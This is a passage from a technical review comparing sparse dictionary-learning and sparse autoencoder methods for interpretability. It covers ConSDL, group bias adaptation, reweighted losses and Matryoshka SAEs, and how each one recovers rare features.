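The result provides little evidence about data with longer tails. The rarest feature in these datasets fires about 490 times in a million samples, compared with about three times in Korznikov and colleagues' data. ConSDL trained on a fixed pool of a million samples, so it would have had only about three examples of a feature that rare, however many times it went through the pool.

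### Where per-sample coding failed

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of the same idea, with much worse results. Its method, DL-FISTA, alternates between solving for activations under an L1 penalty and updating the dictionary, without refitting or a similarity penalty. It learned better dictionaries than SAEs when there were few planted features, but failed when there were many.

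FISTA recovered the planted values almost perfectly at every size tested when it used the true dictionary, even for combinations of features absent from the training data, but it did not close the gap when it used a dictionary learned by an SAE. The main problem was therefore the learned directions, rather than how the SAE computed its activations.

Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in their SAEs. With 12,288 equally frequent features, they re-solved for the activations of a trained TopK SAE, but the correlation between those activations and the planted strengths was still 0.02. A better solver helps most when used throughout training, while the dictionary is still being learned.

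The success with the true dictionary agrees with compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If k of n features are active, a suitable non-linear method needs on the order of k ln(n/k) dimensions, provided the dictionary is known and its directions are suitably random. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active, which would need about 920 dimensions with such a method and about 20,000 with a purely linear readout.

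By the same formula, the largest dataset on which ConSDL succeeded needs about 320 dimensions and has 768, while the data of Korznikov and colleagues need about 101 and have 100. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it can't show whether their data are too crowded, but they are clearly much closer to the limit. ConSDL might therefore not do well on their data, despite its scores in 768 dimensions.

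Why did ConSDL succeed where DL-FISTA failed? Choi and colleagues point to their experiment on Pythia-160M, where the basic version left most of the dictionary dead. The full comparison, with λ adjusted so that every version had a similar number of active latents, separates the effects of the two added steps:

| Version | λ | Explained variance | Dead latents | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
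| Sparse coding alone | 3.0 | 0.69 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0 | 3,191 |
| With the similarity cost | 2.9 | 0.72 | 8,652 | 239 |
| With both | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

The similarity cost removed the duplicates that refitting left. Refitting probably prevented dead latents mainly by allowing a lower penalty λ, since halving λ halves the alignment a new latent needs to start learning.

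Choi and colleagues suggest that the collapse of the basic version is the same failure that Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw at larger sizes. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment used a language model, which has no planted features to check against. On the image model CLIP, the basic version had no dead latents. Choi and colleagues also left DL-FISTA out of their comparisons because they couldn't get stable results from it. Removing the refitting step on the planted datasets would be a more direct test.

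### The cost, and the evidence from real models

On Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents, a ConSDL training step took 10.45 microseconds per token on an H100 processor, compared with 1.05 for TopK. At those rates, training on 500 million tokens takes about 87 minutes instead of 9, not counting the time to run the language model. Most of the extra time goes into the solver's 30 iterations, while refitting takes only about 14% of the training step. ConSDL is also slower after training. It has no encoder to produce activations quickly, and computing them took 22 times as long as with TopK.

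Real models have no planted features to check against, so Choi and colleagues judged ConSDL on them mainly by whether separate runs learned the same directions. The cosine similarity between matched latents from different runs averaged 0.84 across two language models and two image models, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

As with matching pursuit, agreement between runs can be misleading for iSAE, a variant of TopK that penalises dictionaries in which different sets of active latents give nearly the same reconstruction. It reached 0.77 on the real models, better than TopK, but only 0.26 on 12,288 planted features with an exponent of 1.0, where it had 10,167 dead latents.

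It is also unclear whether the extra latents in a large ConSDL dictionary represent rare features. On CLIP, a small ConSDL dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six related latents, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Across the four models, 45–55% of the consistent latents in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one, compared with 12–37% for ReLU SAEs. The new latents had distinct directions and were active on partly different inputs, so they weren't duplicates, but many of them could still be refinements of concepts the small dictionary already had.

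Tests on labelled concepts give conflicting results. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that per-sample coding beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets with the language model Gemma-2-2B. Choi and colleagues report average scores of 0.78 for ConSDL and 0.80 for TopK over 113 tasks on Pythia-160M, using the five most useful latents for each task.

### Controlling how often each latent fires

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* keeps the encoder but reserves some latents for features that fire rarely. Its method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into equal groups and gives each group a target firing frequency. The default is ten groups, with targets that fall from 0.1 to 0.001.

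The usual gradient updates train the directions to reduce reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. A separate rule sets each latent's bias, which determines how strong a reading must be before the latent fires. Every 50 steps or so, the training code checks how often each latent has fired since the last adjustment:

- If a latent has fired more often than its target, the code lowers its bias by a fraction of its highest recent reading, to a minimum of −1.
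- If it has fired on less than one sample in a million, the code raises its bias by a fraction of the average highest reading in its group, to a maximum of 0.
- Otherwise the bias stays the same.

The target therefore limits how often a latent fires. Suppose a latent with a target of 0.001 starts to represent a feature that fires on 10% of samples. The rule keeps lowering the latent's bias until the latent responds to only about 1% of those firings, or until the bias reaches its minimum. This makes it harder for common features to take over every latent. It also gives latents for rare features the higher threshold they need when other features interfere.

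The ceiling doesn't guarantee that a reserved latent will represent a rare feature. A latent that fires on one sample in a thousand could instead represent a narrow version of a common feature, such as one breed of dog.

A good detector of a very rare feature could stay silent through a whole check, so the rule for silent latents can harm it, though less severely than resampling can. The rule raises the detector's bias without changing its direction, but repeated increases would make it fire on other features too.

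A simplified version of the method, with one group and a fixed bias, has a proof of full recovery. Two of the proof's conditions rule out most long-tailed data. Every feature must occur at least 1/polylog(n) times as often as the most common one, where n is the number of features and polylog(n) is some fixed power of ln n. Under Zipf's law with exponent α, the most common feature occurs n^α times as often as the rarest, and for any α above zero this ratio exceeds every fixed power of ln n once n is large enough.

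The other condition limits how often features occur together. When one feature is present, the chance that any other given feature is also present must be far below 1/√n. If features fire independently, every feature's firing probability must therefore also be far below 1/√n. For n = 16,384 features, 1/√n is 0.0078, while the most common feature in SynthSAEBench fires with probability 0.4.

The proof also assumes that the SAE's output is scaled down so far that the latents learn independently of one another. Common features then keep influencing how every latent is trained, even after other latents have learned them. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out a benefit of ordinary training, in which a learned feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so new latents are no longer pushed to learn it. An SAE with normal output recovered all the features with far fewer latents than the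 theorem requires.

In one synthetic test, the data had 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three active on each sample, and the SAE had 2,048 latents in a single group. Recovery fell sharply as the co-occurrence of features approached 1/√256, or about 0.06, as the theory predicts. But this test concerns co-occurrence, and by default the paper's generator picks each sample's features at random, so all features are equally frequent. The paper also reports that, as intended, the latents that learn a feature are mostly those whose target firing frequency is close to the feature's own.

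On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, SAEs trained with this method, with about 66,000 latents, reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs with the same share of latents active. Using several groups always worked better than using one. Changing the lowest target made little difference as long as the highest was large enough. The paper presents this as evidence that the method needs little tuning, but reconstruction would barely change whether or not the lowest groups found rare features. The method's main advantage over ConSDL is its low overhead, since it only tracks each latent's firing count and highest reading.

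### Changing the weights in the reconstruction error

The squared error favours common features, so an obvious remedy is to weight it differently. Cui and colleagues do this in their reweighted SAE, but for another purpose. They want to reduce the shrinking and vanishing that occur when overlapping features fire together. Their loss is

‖Γ(x − x̂)‖²

where Γ multiplies the error in dimension i by a weight γᵢ. Their theory recommends small weights for dimensions that mix several features and larger ones for dimensions that mainly carry one. The mixing is unknown in practice, so they use γᵢ = sᵢ^α, where sᵢ is the variance of the activations in that dimension and α is usually 1.

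They tested this on their toy network of 200 equally frequent features. When the features were dense, the reweighted SAE's latents matched the planted values more closely than an ordinary SAE's, and both SAEs reconstructed the activations about equally well. When the features were sparse, there was little to gain. On Pythia-160M, the weights raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. The method restores the strength of features that interfere with one another, but these tests don't show that it finds features missing from the dictionary.

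The variance rule doesn't always match the theory. In Cui and colleagues' example, one feature has a dimension to itself and two others share a dimension as opposites. If the three features are independent and have equal variance, the shared dimension has twice the variance of the other. With α = 1, its squared error gets four times the weight, although under the theory it should get less. The rule improved the results anyway, so it may work for some other reason.

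The rule could even make rare features harder to recover. Common features produce most of the variance, so the dimensions they dominate get the largest weights. A rare feature that lies mainly in the other dimensions would then get less weight than it does in an ordinary SAE. When feature directions are random and all features are equally frequent, every dimension has nearly the same variance, so the weights have almost no effect.

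A weighting for rare features would have to favour the samples that contain them, but those samples are hard to identify without already knowing the features. Muhamed and colleagues got a similar effect by choosing training text so that the features of one subject were more common in it.

### Nested dictionaries

In Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, Matryoshka SAEs shifted recovery slightly towards features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones. Their total recovery was no better than that of BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

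The losses among the most common features may come from the small first portion of the dictionary, which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. When many features share the space, a few latents can reduce the error more by blending several common features than by matching one each.

The training loss gives no reason to expect better recovery of the rarest features. If the dictionary has four nested portions, a latent in the first portion lowers all four squared errors, while a latent that appears only in the last portion lowers just one of them. Common features end up in the earlier portions, so they gain weight relative to rare features.

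A nested dictionary can still help a rare feature that is the child of a common one. In an ordinary SAE, the child's latent may absorb part of the parent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent is usually at the front, where there is no latent for the child, so the parent's latent has to fire whenever the parent is present. The child's latent then only needs to add what is specific to the child. This may be why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka SAEs the best at matching features in SynthSAEBench, where most features belong to such hierarchies. The features in Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data are independent, so there was no such absorption to prevent.
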